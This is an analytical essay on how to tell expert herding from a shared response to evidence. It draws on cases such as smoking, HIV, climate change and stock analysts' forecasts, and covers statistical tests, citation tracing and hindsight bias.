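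Muller's team used records from more than 36,000 stations, about five times as many as earlier groups had used. In 2011 they reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which closely matched the earlier results. Rural stations showed almost the same warming as the full set, and so did stations that critics had rated as poor. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had organized those ratings, had promised to accept whatever Muller found but rejected the result.

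Muller's work was an excellent test of whether the land had warmed, but a weaker test of the cause. In 2012 he announced that people had caused almost all the warming, because carbon dioxide matched the temperature curve better than solar activity did. Many things have risen since 1750, so a matching curve is less convincing evidence than Manabe and Wetherald's prediction about the stratosphere.

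In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, had picked McKitrick, John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin and Roy Spencer to write it. They accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet, but argued that climate models exaggerate the warming and that it will do less economic damage than commonly believed. Curry had long argued that the UN's climate panel biases the science by seeking consensus.

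More than 85 scientists replied in September with over 400 pages of criticism, accusing the Energy Department's five authors of citing evidence selectively and misrepresenting studies. The National Academies concluded the same month that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases was "beyond scientific dispute". The number of critics is weak evidence by itself, but some of their complaints are easy to check. In 2019 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues had compared 17 climate projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened later. Fourteen were consistent with the observed warming after the researchers adjusted for the difference between expected and actual emissions. Hausfather said that the Energy Department's authors had used one figure from the study's supplementary material to cast doubt on models and ignored its main finding.

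The five were right that some recent models warm too fast, but the UN panel had already recognized this in 2021 and given those models less weight. Christy and Spencer's own satellite record also supports the consensus that the world is warming. In the 1990s it showed little warming, and skeptics often cited it. Other researchers then found errors in the pair's corrections for the satellites' drifting orbits. The corrected record shows the lower atmosphere warming by about 0.15°C per decade since 1979.

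### Why these agreements lasted, and why they looked suspicious

The different kinds of evidence that smoking causes cancer would have to be wrong for different reasons, whereas the reports available to analysts of Iraq's weapons could all be false for the same reason. Patients might misremember how much they smoked, but that can't explain why healthy people who reported their habits in advance later developed cancer at such different rates, or why mice developed tumors after Ernst Wynder and colleagues painted their skin with tobacco tar in 1953. The thermometers and satellites used to measure global warming also have different sources of error.

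Opponents also helped to test these claims, sometimes unintentionally. Muller set out to check the temperature record, while Fisher proposed explanations precise enough for others to refute. Duesberg's theory implied that drug users without HIV would get AIDS and that treatment would kill patients. In each case the experts' view passed a test it could have failed. Nobody had tested the advice on dietary fat as severely before officials announced that there was "no doubt" about it.

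Someone looking for herding could still have found plenty of reasons for suspicion:

- **Smoking:** The *British Medical Journal* wanted a publicity campaign while leading statisticians still had doubts. Several of Cornfield's co-authors, including Hammond and Wynder, had run the studies they were defending.
- **HIV:** In 2000 more than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. Most can't have examined all the evidence for themselves. In 1993 the editor of *Nature* had openly argued against giving Duesberg a right of reply.
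- **Climate change:** In an email from 2004 that hackers released five years later, the British climatologist Phil Jones promised to keep two papers out of the UN panel's next report, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". McKitrick was an author of one of them.

Jones failed to keep the two papers out of the panel's 2007 report, which cited both. A British inquiry found no reason to doubt his team's honesty, but criticized a consistent lack of openness. The email is still evidence that he wanted to act as a gatekeeper, and he isn't excused because the planet is warming.

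Some herding may well have occurred in these cases too. Most doctors who accepted in 1984 that HIV causes AIDS were trusting a few virologists, who turned out to be right, and the best evidence arrived years later. By contrast, Cornfield could already cite several kinds of evidence in 1959, five years before the Surgeon General's report on smoking. The panel behind that report was also better than the one that endorsed low-fat diets in 1984. None of its ten members had taken a public position on smoking, and both health groups and tobacco companies could veto candidates.

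### Stomach ulcers and other stories of vindicated mavericks

People who suspect herding often cite Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two Australian doctors who discovered that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most stomach ulcers. In the popular version, the medical establishment blamed ulcers on stress and acid and ridiculed the two doctors for years, until Marshall drank the bacteria to prove his point.

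Doctors' resistance to the idea that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes ulcers was shorter and more reasonable than the charge of herding suggests. Marshall and Warren first grew the bacterium in 1982, and *The Lancet* published their letters about it in 1983 and their full paper in 1984. An Australian conference rejected Marshall's report in 1983, but a meeting of specialists in Brussels welcomed it the same year. When Marshall drank the bacteria in 1984, he got an inflamed stomach but no ulcer. Many people carry the bacterium and never get ulcers, so doctors had good reason to ask for trials in patients.

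Those trials took several years. In one of the most convincing, published in 1993, Enno Hentschel and colleagues gave ulcer patients the usual acid-reducing drug along with either antibiotics or a placebo. Within a year, ulcers had returned in 8% of the patients given antibiotics and 86% of those given the placebo. In February 1994, eleven years after the first letters, an NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who had the infection. Marshall and Warren received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

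The complaint is stronger for the decades before 1982. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined samples from 1,180 stomachs and found no such bacteria, probably because he used an unsuitable stain. His study discouraged others from looking. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, but he could not get his results published, and a disciplinary committee fined him. Palmer's result misled doctors whether or not they copied one another, though more of them could have repeated his work.

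Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a popular list of scientists whose colleagues had supposedly ridiculed them before they proved right, and judged that only about a third fit that description. Physicists ignored Hannes Alfvén's ideas for thirty years, and geologists resisted J Harlen Bretz's theory that enormous floods had carved part of Washington State. But although the chemist Svante Arrhenius's examiners disliked his thesis, one of Europe's leading chemists traveled to Sweden to try to recruit him. The list's compiler conceded that nobody had ridiculed Francis Crick and James Watson. Most of the ten had allies throughout, and Alexander estimated that acceptance took perhaps ten years on average and very rarely thirty.

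Ten names are a small sample, and Alexander admits that his favorable view of science is hard to refute, since he can count every corrected error as a success. The list would not include a scientist whose field permanently suppressed a correct idea. It also leaves out mavericks who were wrong, such as Duesberg, so it can't be used to estimate how often mavericks turn out to be right.

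## Tests that separate herding from a shared response to evidence

Experts who copy one another tend to give similar answers, and so do experts who read the same data. In Emory Business' *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), the finance professor Narasimhan Jegadeesh describes both among stock analysts. Many may raise their profit forecasts for a company at about the same time because it has just announced good results. But less able analysts may imitate better ones in the hope of higher pay.

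*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) shows with a one-step proof that no pattern of opinions, not even a tight cluster around one leader, can rule out a common source. Suppose a document lists what each expert will conclude, and each expert reads only his or her own line. The experts' conclusions will match one another exactly as closely as the lines do, even though nobody sees anyone else's answer.

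Some patterns in experts' conclusions suggest copying more strongly than others, but the conclusions alone are not enough to demonstrate it. It helps to know when the experts reached their conclusions, what they had read, how much they should have differed by chance, or what turned out to be true.

### How many independent experts a group is worth

Even without knowing why experts agree, we can calculate how much their agreement is worth. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, and their errors are typically the same size. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the mean squared error by *n*. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides it only by

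*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If 100 experts have errors that correlate at 0.5, the effective number of independent experts is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or 1.98. Their average estimate is about as accurate as the average of two independent experts' estimates.

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
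| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number of independent experts can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so adding experts soon helps very little. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice between two people, means that a group of any size is worth at most ten independent experts.

Shared evidence and herding can produce the same correlation between experts' errors, so their agreement should be discounted equally in both cases, and the correlation alone cannot show which one occurred. Suppose 100 experts rely on the same flawed survey, and each adds a separate error as large as the survey's. Their errors correlate at 0.5. Now suppose each expert has separate evidence but reports the midpoint between their own estimate and a famous colleague's. If the colleague is as accurate as they are, their errors again correlate at 0.5.

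The experts who moved their estimates toward their colleague's could improve the group's average by revealing their original estimates. The average's typical error would fall from about half of one expert's error to a tenth of it.

The formula requires the correlation between errors, not between opinions. Two perfect forecasters always agree, but they have no errors to correlate. Researchers can estimate the correlation for people who make the same kind of forecast every month, but for a single question, such as whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2002, they largely have to guess.

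De Oliveira and his co-authors work out what to do if we know how reliable each source is but nothing about how the sources' errors are related. In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu. Treatment does 30 points of good for someone with Covid and 20 points of harm to someone with flu. Coughing occurs in 90% of people with Covid and 50% of people with flu. Treating everyone who coughs therefore gains ½(0.9 × 30 − 0.5 × 20), or 8.5 points on average. A rule that uses only fever, which is more common with flu, gains 6.5. No rule that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5, because the symptoms might overlap in the least helpful way.

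When there are two possible truths and two possible actions, the safest policy is to follow the best single source and ignore the rest. This is very cautious, and someone who knows even roughly how the sources are related can often do better by combining them.

### When experts differ too little

People who work from separate samples should disagree somewhat by chance. Suppose an election is exactly even and ten pollsters each question 1,000 randomly chosen voters. Each poll has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so it has about a 47% chance of landing within one point of 50%. All ten should do so in only about one in 1,800 such elections.

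If ten polls agree more closely than chance variation should allow, some pollsters might have nudged their results toward the others' or withheld an odd result. But polls can also agree this closely without herding, because many pollsters adjust their samples to match how people voted in the last election. Since most people vote for the same party again, this adjustment removes some of the chance variation, and pollsters who make it will get similar results without looking at one another's.

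We can compare polls in this way without waiting for the election, but the method works only where we can calculate how much disagreement to expect. Nobody can say, for example, how much ten cardiologists should disagree after reading the same trials.

### When experts miss by more than they differ

Once the outcome is known, researchers can compare how far experts were from the truth with how far they were from one another. *Experts' earning forecasts* (Guedj and Bouchaud, 2005) makes this comparison for analysts who forecast the profits of about 2,800 companies in America, Europe and Japan between 1987 and 2004. The error of the average forecast was typically three to ten times the spread among the analysts' forecasts. (The ratios the paper lists for separate markets are higher, from about 7 to about 40, possibly because they compare squared errors.) Forecasts made a year ahead were no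 more accurate than assuming that profits would stay the same.

Gualdi and De Martino (2009) explain in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* that this ratio should be close to 1 if forecasters are fully independent. Each would have different partial information, so their forecasts would differ from one another about as much as they differed from the truth. Guedj and Bouchaud considered whether the analysts might have agreed because they were all competent and had the same information. They rejected this, arguing that information that led to such large errors must have been ambiguous, and that independent analysts would have read it in different ways. They concluded that only copying could explain the pattern.

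But information can be missing as well as ambiguous. Suppose ten analysts would each have misjudged a company's profits by about $1 a share, but an unforeseeable recession lowers profits by $5 a share. Their forecasts then miss by about five times as much as they differ from one another, even though nobody copied anyone. More years of data don't solve the problem if each year brings its own surprise.

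Guedj and Bouchaud's own results make common surprises plausible. They found that errors were correlated within industries and that finance stood out from the rest, as we would expect if shocks hit whole industries at once. But copying can also produce high ratios. Gualdi and De Martino simulated 1,000 forecasters who learned from experience whether to trust their own information or follow a group of acquaintances. The ratio rose to about 5 when forecasting ability was spread most unevenly. A high ratio is therefore weak evidence of herding unless we can rule out a common surprise.

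### Allowing for surprises that affect everyone

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test that allows for common surprises. It relies on the fact that herding pulls a forecast toward the consensus, here the average of analysts' forecasts. Suppose an analyst expects profits of $10 a share when the consensus is $6, but publishes a forecast of $8 so as not to stand out. If her private estimates are right on average, profits will usually be higher than her published forecast. Likewise, when she privately expects less than the consensus, profits will usually be lower than the forecast she publishes.

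To apply the test, researchers calculate two percentages:

- Of the forecasts above the consensus, how many proved too high?
- Of the forecasts below the consensus, how many proved too low?

One test of analysts' forecasts takes the percentage of above-consensus forecasts that turn out too high and the percentage of below-consensus forecasts that turn out too low, then averages the two. Honest forecasts should give about 50%. Herding gives less, and analysts who exaggerate their disagreement with the consensus give more. If a recession makes every forecast too high, the percentages are 100% and 0%, and the average is still 50%. This protects the test against false alarms, but it also means that very large surprises can hide real herding.

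Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite of herding. Analysts whose own information pointed away from the consensus tended to make forecasts too far in that direction, especially when they had little information. This fits Ottaviani and Sørensen's argument that some forecasters contradict their predecessors to appear skilled.

A less flattering explanation is that the analysts' disagreements were partly noise, meaning differences that reflect no useful information. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, shows that noise alone can make forecasters appear to exaggerate. Suppose several economists see figures that point to 2% growth, and each adds or subtracts a little according to mood, without looking at the others' forecasts. An economist in a good mood will forecast more growth than the consensus, and probably more than actually occurs, so the test will count her as exaggerating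 her disagreement.

Clements also examined tests that use only forecasters' revisions, so they don't require knowing the outcome. An economist seems to be herding if she regularly lowers her forecast for next year when it was above the consensus the quarter before. But noise distorts this test too, in the opposite direction. The cheerful economist's next mood will probably be closer to average, so her forecast will fall back toward everyone else's. The same economists, who have never copied anyone, will therefore appear to herd by this test and to exaggerate by the earlier one.

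Economists who are slow to take in news can also look like they are herding. If some update their forecasts only occasionally, the consensus already reflects news that their forecasts don't. When they do update, they move toward the consensus because they have read the news, not because they have followed their colleagues.

The results of revision tests also depend on what researchers assume the forecasters had seen. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt studied forecasts for nine currencies up to 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. When they assumed that forecasters knew the current consensus, revisions suggested herding in 86% of cases. When they used an earlier consensus, which forecasters could certainly have seen, only 44% of cases showed a significant effect. A test based on forecast errors found neither herding nor exaggeration in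 51% of cases, and exaggeration was more common than herding in the rest. They concluded that the forecasters disagreed mainly because of noise and differences in outlook.

Clements likewise found little sign of herding when he tested American economists' forecasts of inflation and growth between 1981 and 2013. This is some evidence against the idea that economists missed the 2008 crisis because they followed one another. But the survey he used publishes forecasts without the forecasters' names, so those economists had little reason to fear being wrong alone. Economists at the IMF, who had to sign their work, may have behaved differently.

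### Why researchers still disagree about stock analysts

*Do Analysts Herd?* (Jegadeesh and Kim, 2010) tested for herding among stock analysts by examining how share prices responded to their buy and sell recommendations. Prices moved more when a new recommendation departed from the consensus than when it came closer. Jegadeesh and Kim infer that analysts herd and that investors, knowing this, pay more attention to those who break away. Analysts at larger brokerages seemed more likely to herd. Share prices are indirect evidence, though, since investors might also react strongly to an unusual recommendation simply because it surprises them.

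*Do financial analysts herd?* instead examines what happens when more analysts follow a company. In its model, forecasts then move closer together if analysts gain from agreeing and further apart if they gain from standing out. The paper reports strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. Gualdi and De Martino also cite a 2006 study by Krishnan, Lim and Zhou, which estimated that around 75% of analysts herd and about 10% do the opposite.

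Some of these findings may be compatible because, as in the cascade model, coarse answers leave more room for herding. An analyst who must choose between "buy", "hold" and "sell" can hide more of her own evidence than one who forecasts profits to the cent, and no profit announcement will prove her recommendation wrong. But this can't reconcile the conflicting results about profit forecasts, because researchers there mostly study the same kind of prediction with different assumptions.

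Stock analysts leave thousands of dated forecasts that researchers can compare with actual profits, and few other experts leave such good records. If researchers still can't agree on whether analysts herd, statistics are unlikely to show whether a single historical consensus came from herding. That usually requires evidence of how the experts arrived at their views.

### Measurements that follow earlier measurements

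A physical constant doesn't change, so independent measurements of it should scatter around its true value regardless of publication order. If each new value is close to the last published one, and the values move slowly toward the true value over many years, experimenters may be trusting earlier results more than their own.

The best-known example is the charge of the electron. Robert Millikan measured it by observing how charged oil drops moved in an electric field. The value he published in 1913 was about 0.6% too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The astronomer Bonnie Buratti, quoted on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, writes that later experimenters "all seemed to get Millikan's number". She has done the experiment and says nobody can do it successfully without discarding most of the data. She thinks the later experimenters kept the values that agreed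 with earlier results.

Experimenters who repeated Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge could have thrown out results that disagreed with his, but anyone who used his figure for the viscosity of air would have made the same error honestly. The calculated charge depends on viscosity to the power of 3/2, so a figure 0.4% too low makes the charge about 0.6% too low. Around 1930, physicists calculated the charge from X-ray measurements of crystals, which do not involve the viscosity of air, and got a higher value. New measurements of viscosity then explained most of the difference. Finding out whether experimenters had also thrown out awkward results would require checking their notebooks.

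Cook's other example, also from Buratti, is Mercury. For about eighty years astronomers believed that it turned once every 24 hours, and for the next eighty that it always kept the same face toward the sun. In 1965 radar showed that it turns three times for every two trips around the sun. Expectation may have influenced what astronomers saw, but they also shared a misleading view. Mercury is visible only near the horizon around sunrise and sunset, and by coincidence it shows nearly the same face each time it is well placed for observers on Earth, so careful astronomers could have made the later mistake independently.

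Old records sometimes allow a better test. A reader commenting on Cook's post says that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for about thirty years, until a new study found 46. Scientists who then looked back at the old studies, the reader says, could find only 46 there too. If so, shared evidence can't explain the mistake, because the earlier biologists had good evidence in front of them and miscounted it to match what others had reported.

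### Tracing a claim through its citations

Published papers cite their sources, so researchers can trace a claim back to its original evidence, much as investigators traced the reports about Iraq's mobile plants to Curveball. The most thorough example concerns inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibers produce beta amyloid, a protein also found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the muscle. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped 242 papers that discussed this belief and the 675 citations they used to support their statements.

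Four papers with data supporting the claim came from a single laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers contained data that weakened or refuted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibers in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibers. Yet the four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

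Most authors were connected to the data only through other people's summaries. Greenberg counted about 220,000 chains in which one paper cites another, which cites a third, and so on. One review article was on 63% of these chains. At least one of four reviews by the same research group was on 95%, compared with 8% for four papers chosen at random. None of the four reviews contained new data.

The claim also changed as it spread. Three papers cited another study as confirming it, though that study had found no sign of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. One paper suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it as showing that they come first. Greenberg found similar distortions in successful applications for government research grants, so the distortions may also have influenced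 which studies received money.

Greenberg's map provides direct evidence of double counting, which no statistical comparison of opinions could do. He also simulated what would have happened if authors who cited favorable data had cited equally relevant unfavorable data. In his simulation, five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities. But his method can't show that the claim was false, and an author may read the original data and still cite a review for convenience. Greenberg mapped only one claim, so we can't tell how unusual his figures are until someone makes similar maps for claims that proved correct.

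### What changed people's minds

To tell whether experts were responding to evidence or following prominent people, a historian can check whether their opinions changed when new evidence appeared or when those people spoke. This requires dated records of the experts' opinions, the evidence and the prominent people's statements.

Some earlier cases are easy to classify by whether new evidence came before the change in position. An NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcers in 1994, soon after convincing trials. Most leading entrants in the ImageNet contest adopted neural networks within a year of seeing one win. By contrast, American officials extended advice about dietary fat to the whole population in 1977 and 1980 without a new trial showing that the diet worked.

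The timing of a change in expert opinion is often ambiguous. Prominent people may speak because new evidence has persuaded them, and evidence may circulate privately long before publication, as Minsky and Papert's arguments about perceptrons did. Experts also need time to absorb a result, so a delay doesn't prove that they were waiting for prominent colleagues to speak first.

The best comparisons use an event that changes someone's influence without adding any evidence. Azoulay and his colleagues, for example, studied eminent scientists who died prematurely. A scientist's death is not evidence about whether his theories were right, so when outsiders began publishing more in his specialty, his absence was the likely reason. The same approach could work when a powerful editor retires or a funding agency changes its director, as long as the change had nothing to do with the disputed theory.

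Evidence of private opinions, such as the Federal Reserve's transcripts and the mortgage managers' house purchases, can help distinguish reputational herding from a cascade. An organizer can also test for influence directly by asking experts for their answers before and after they see their colleagues' answers. But experts may change their answers because of a good argument rather than deference. To tell the two apart, the organizer could show some experts only their colleagues' conclusions and show others the reasons as well.

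### Miller's conditions for trusting a consensus

The philosopher Boaz Miller starts from the opposite direction and asks when we have good reason to think that a consensus reflects knowledge. In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), he argues that it probably does when shared knowledge is the best explanation for the agreement. He gives three conditions:

- **Social calibration:** The experts mean the same thing by their terms, and share basic assumptions and standards of evidence. Otherwise they may only seem to agree.
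- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion.
- **Social diversity:** The people who agree differ in background, politics, employer and so on, which makes it less likely that a common bias or interest explains their agreement.

The consensus that smoking causes lung cancer does well on consilience, because patients' histories, long-term studies of healthy people and animal experiments all supported it. The dietary-fat consensus does badly on calibration, because some of the bodies that seemed to support one another warned about saturated fat for people at high risk, while others warned about all fat for everyone.

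Miller's conditions are useful because they direct attention to what could have produced an agreement, but they are hard to apply from outside. Agreement between different kinds of evidence may be only "apparent". Readers of the 2002 estimate on Iraq thought they were seeing several kinds of evidence for mobile weapons plants, when nearly all of it came from one man. Diversity can also mislead. The IMF's economists came from many countries, but most had learned the same kind of macroeconomics, so differences in nationality offered little protection against gaps in the theory. Diversity protects against shared error when people differ in ways that would lead them to make different mistakes.

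Calibration and diversity can also conflict. Experts often come to share standards of evidence by training together, and that training may give them the same blind spots. So Miller's conditions can't replace tracing evidence to its sources.

### Which tests work before the outcome is known

Tests that compare forecasts with outcomes need many similar forecasts, so they are of little use for a single question. They also come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust a consensus, and investigators who already know the outcome may judge the experts too harshly. The table shows which tests can be used before the outcome is known.

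| Test | Data needed | Usable before the outcome is known? | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little spread | Separate results with a known margin of chance error | Yes | Methods that reduce chance variation |
| Error against spread | Many forecasts and their outcomes | No | A surprise that affects everyone |
| Direction of errors relative to the consensus | Many individual forecasts, the consensus at the time, and outcomes | No | Noise, which looks like exaggeration |
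| Revisions toward the consensus | Successive dated forecasts of the same event by the same people | Yes | Noise and slow updating, which can look like herding |
| Reactions of share prices | Dated recommendations and prices | Yes | Investors' surprise at unusual recommendations |
| Sequence of measurements | Dated values with stated errors, and ideally laboratory notebooks | Partly: a suspicious lack of scatter shows early, but a slow drift takes years | Shared instruments or assumptions |
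| Citation tracing | The papers that make a claim and the works they cite | Yes | Authors who read the data but cite a review |
| Timing | Dated opinions, evidence and statements by prominent people | Yes | Prominent people who are themselves responding to new evidence |
| Private against public opinion | Confidential answers, private records or personal decisions | Yes, if people will share them | Sincere belief in a copied answer |
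| Miller's conditions | Knowledge of the evidence and of the people who agree | Yes | Evidence or people that only seem varied |

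## Which warning signs were visible beforehand, and what they are worth

Few outsiders can trace hundreds of citations or read confidential minutes. Critics who suspect herding usually rely on warning signs instead, meaning features of a consensus that people could notice before they knew whether it was right. Seven signs recur in accounts of failed consensuses:

- Many reports rest on a few sources.
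- Experts record a dissent or caveat, then leave it out of their summaries.
- Experts treat contrary evidence as confirmation.
- Prominent experts or official bodies endorse a claim before anyone has run a decisive test.
- Dissenters' careers suffer.
- Experts' forecasts lie closer together than their past errors justify.
- Nobody says what finding would change their mind.

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often in herded consensuses than in those whose members weighed the evidence themselves. So we also have to look for these signs in consensuses that held up.

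### The signs in eight cases

In the table, "at the time" means someone outside the group could have noticed the sign then, from what the experts had published or, for Iraq, from the secret estimate that policymakers received. "Later" means the evidence came out only afterwards. "Absent" means the main accounts describe no clear instance, and "n/a" means the experts published no comparable set of forecasts. The last three columns cover the consensuses that held up.

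| Sign | Iraq's weapons | Dietary fat | Economy before 2008 | Neural networks | Over-population | Smoking | HIV | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many reports, few sources | Later | At the time | Later | At the time | At the time | Absent | At the time | At the time |
| Dissent or caveats dropped | At the time | At the time | At the time | At the time | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
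| Contrary evidence taken as confirmation | At the time | Absent | Later | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Endorsement before a decisive test | At the time | At the time | At the time | At the time | At the time | At the time | At the time | At the time |
| Career cost to dissent | Later | At the time | Later | At the time | Absent | Absent | At the time | Later |
| Forecasts too close together | n/a | n/a | At the time | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a | Absent |
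| No finding that would change minds | At the time | At the time | At the time | Absent | Later | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Many of these entries are debatable, and anyone who fills in such a table today knows which consensuses failed. Failures also attract official inquiries, which uncover more warning signs, whereas no commission asked doctors in the 1960s whether they were afraid to doubt that smoking causes cancer.

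Endorsement came before a decisive test in all eight cases, so early endorsement can't help us tell the cases apart. In 1995, for example, the UN's climate panel announced a "discernible human influence" on the climate while satellite data still seemed to show little warming. Governments often have to act before the best evidence arrives, and sometimes the decisive test would be unethical, as it would have been for smoking.

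Damage to dissenters' careers is hardly a more useful warning sign, since Duesberg lost his grant for opposing a consensus that was right. Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?*, an essay that warns readers about herding, notes that a biochemist who rejects atomic theory isn't likely to get far. It also concedes that the debate over evolution seems to have many of the problems the essay describes, although the consensus there is almost surely right.

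Two signs appear in four of the five failed or disputed cases and in none of the three that held up: experts dropped dissents or caveats, and nobody said what would change their mind. But there are only eight cases. If four of the eight had a sign for reasons unrelated to the outcome, all four would be among the failed or disputed cases about 7% of the time (in 5 of the 70 possible arrangements). With seven signs to examine, at least one such pattern could easily occur by chance.

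Some of the entries marked "absent" were also close calls. Doll and Hill stopped asking about inhaling after the first answers counted against their hypothesis. Ehrlich gave dates for the famines he predicted, so he seemed willing to be proved wrong, and it became clear only later that he would not accept the result. Minsky and Papert called for research that might prove them wrong about multilayer networks, but many who cited their book ignored this.

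Experts whose consensus was sound also explained away awkward results. Climate scientists, for example, suspected errors in the satellite record, and they were right. But American nutrition researchers also blamed their methods when their studies found no benefit from eating less fat. Officials went further over Iraq, citing the inspectors' failure to find mobile weapons plants as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden them. The evidence for the economy is weaker, because members of the Federal Reserve's committee only tended to interpret troubling facts favorably, and outsiders couldn't see this until the transcripts came out.

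Only macroeconomists and climate scientists regularly published comparable forecasts. By 2001 Loungani had shown how rarely economists foresaw recessions, so readers had reason to distrust a narrow range of growth forecasts in 2007. Climate scientists were more open about their uncertainty. In 1979 an American committee estimated that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, and the UN panel gave the same range in 2013.

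Warning signs were often visible to some people but not others. The secret 2002 estimate on Iraq recorded the Energy Department's dissent over the aluminum tubes, but the public version, released the same month, mentioned only that some specialists disagreed, without identifying them. Even policymakers could not tell how few sources supported the claims about mobile plants.

The table also sorts the cases by whether the experts were right, not by whether they herded.

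### Why the signs look clearer afterwards

Janis counted America's failure to prepare for the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 among his examples of groupthink. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the intelligence available before the attack, was more forgiving. "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, but beforehand it is obscure and could mean several things.

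*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports three experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. In the first experiment, Israeli students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read nothing about how the war ended. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of them read something false.

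In one version of the experiment, students who had read nothing about the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average. Those who had read that the British won gave them 57%, though both groups otherwise had the same facts. Fischhoff used four events and made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, people who had read that an outcome happened thought it more likely. On average, reading this raised the probability they gave the outcome by 10.8 percentage points and roughly doubled the odds.

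Being told the outcome also changed which facts students thought were important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses, and students rated the relevance of this fact on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.8 among those told that the British won, 4.1 among those told that the Gurkhas won, and 4.3 among those told neither. Similarly, an ordinary feature of a consensus can look like a warning sign once the consensus has failed.

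Fischhoff then tested whether people could ignore what they knew.

| Experiment | What the students estimated | Average rise for an outcome they had read about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How likely each outcome was | 10.8 points |
| 2 | What they would have answered without knowing the outcome | 9.2 points |
| 3 | What other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered | 8.7 points |

An investigator who asks what analysts should have noticed before a failure is in much the same position as the students in the third experiment.

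Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth found that hindsight also distorts people's memories of their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of events such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. Up to six months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they really had. Economists who now recall serious doubts in 2006 could be making the same mistake.

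Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a success by Chen and colleagues in 2021, who repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call moderate. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Their pooled comparisons showed an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT also lists a 2024 failure, but its title and result are so similar to theirs that the two may describe the same participants. Hindsight bias is probably real, since researchers have also found it in many other settings, including medical diagnosis. But its size is uncertain, and Fischhoff's figures may be too high.

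### Groupthink symptoms in successful groups

People mostly look for herding after something has gone wrong. According to *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993), early support for the theory of groupthink came almost entirely from retrospective case studies. Janis did examine two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that the people responsible had avoided groupthink, but he already knew how each case had ended.

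In the official report on the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) counted twice as many statements that fitted groupthink as statements that contradicted it, and the proportion that fitted rose in the last 24 hours before the launch. But they had no comparison group, as they admitted, and records of a successful launch might contain just as many statements that fitted groupthink. Aldag and Fuller add that the rise might simply show people settling on a decision, as any group must.

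*Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) compared the leadership teams of seven large American companies, each at a time when it was succeeding and a time when it was failing. The failing teams resembled Janis's description of groupthink more closely, but successful teams also had some of its features, such as close bonds, a taste for risk and strong, opinionated leaders. Some failing teams showed nearly the opposite of groupthink, arguing so much that they split into factions.

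Good procedures can also end in failure. In 1992 Philip Tetlock and colleagues reanalyzed some well-known American decisions, including the attempts to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship Cambodian forces seized in 1975, and the American hostages in Iran in 1980. Both operations went badly. Yet the policymakers in both cases showed many more signs of careful deliberation than of groupthink, according to a passage quoted by Choi and Kim (1999) in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*.

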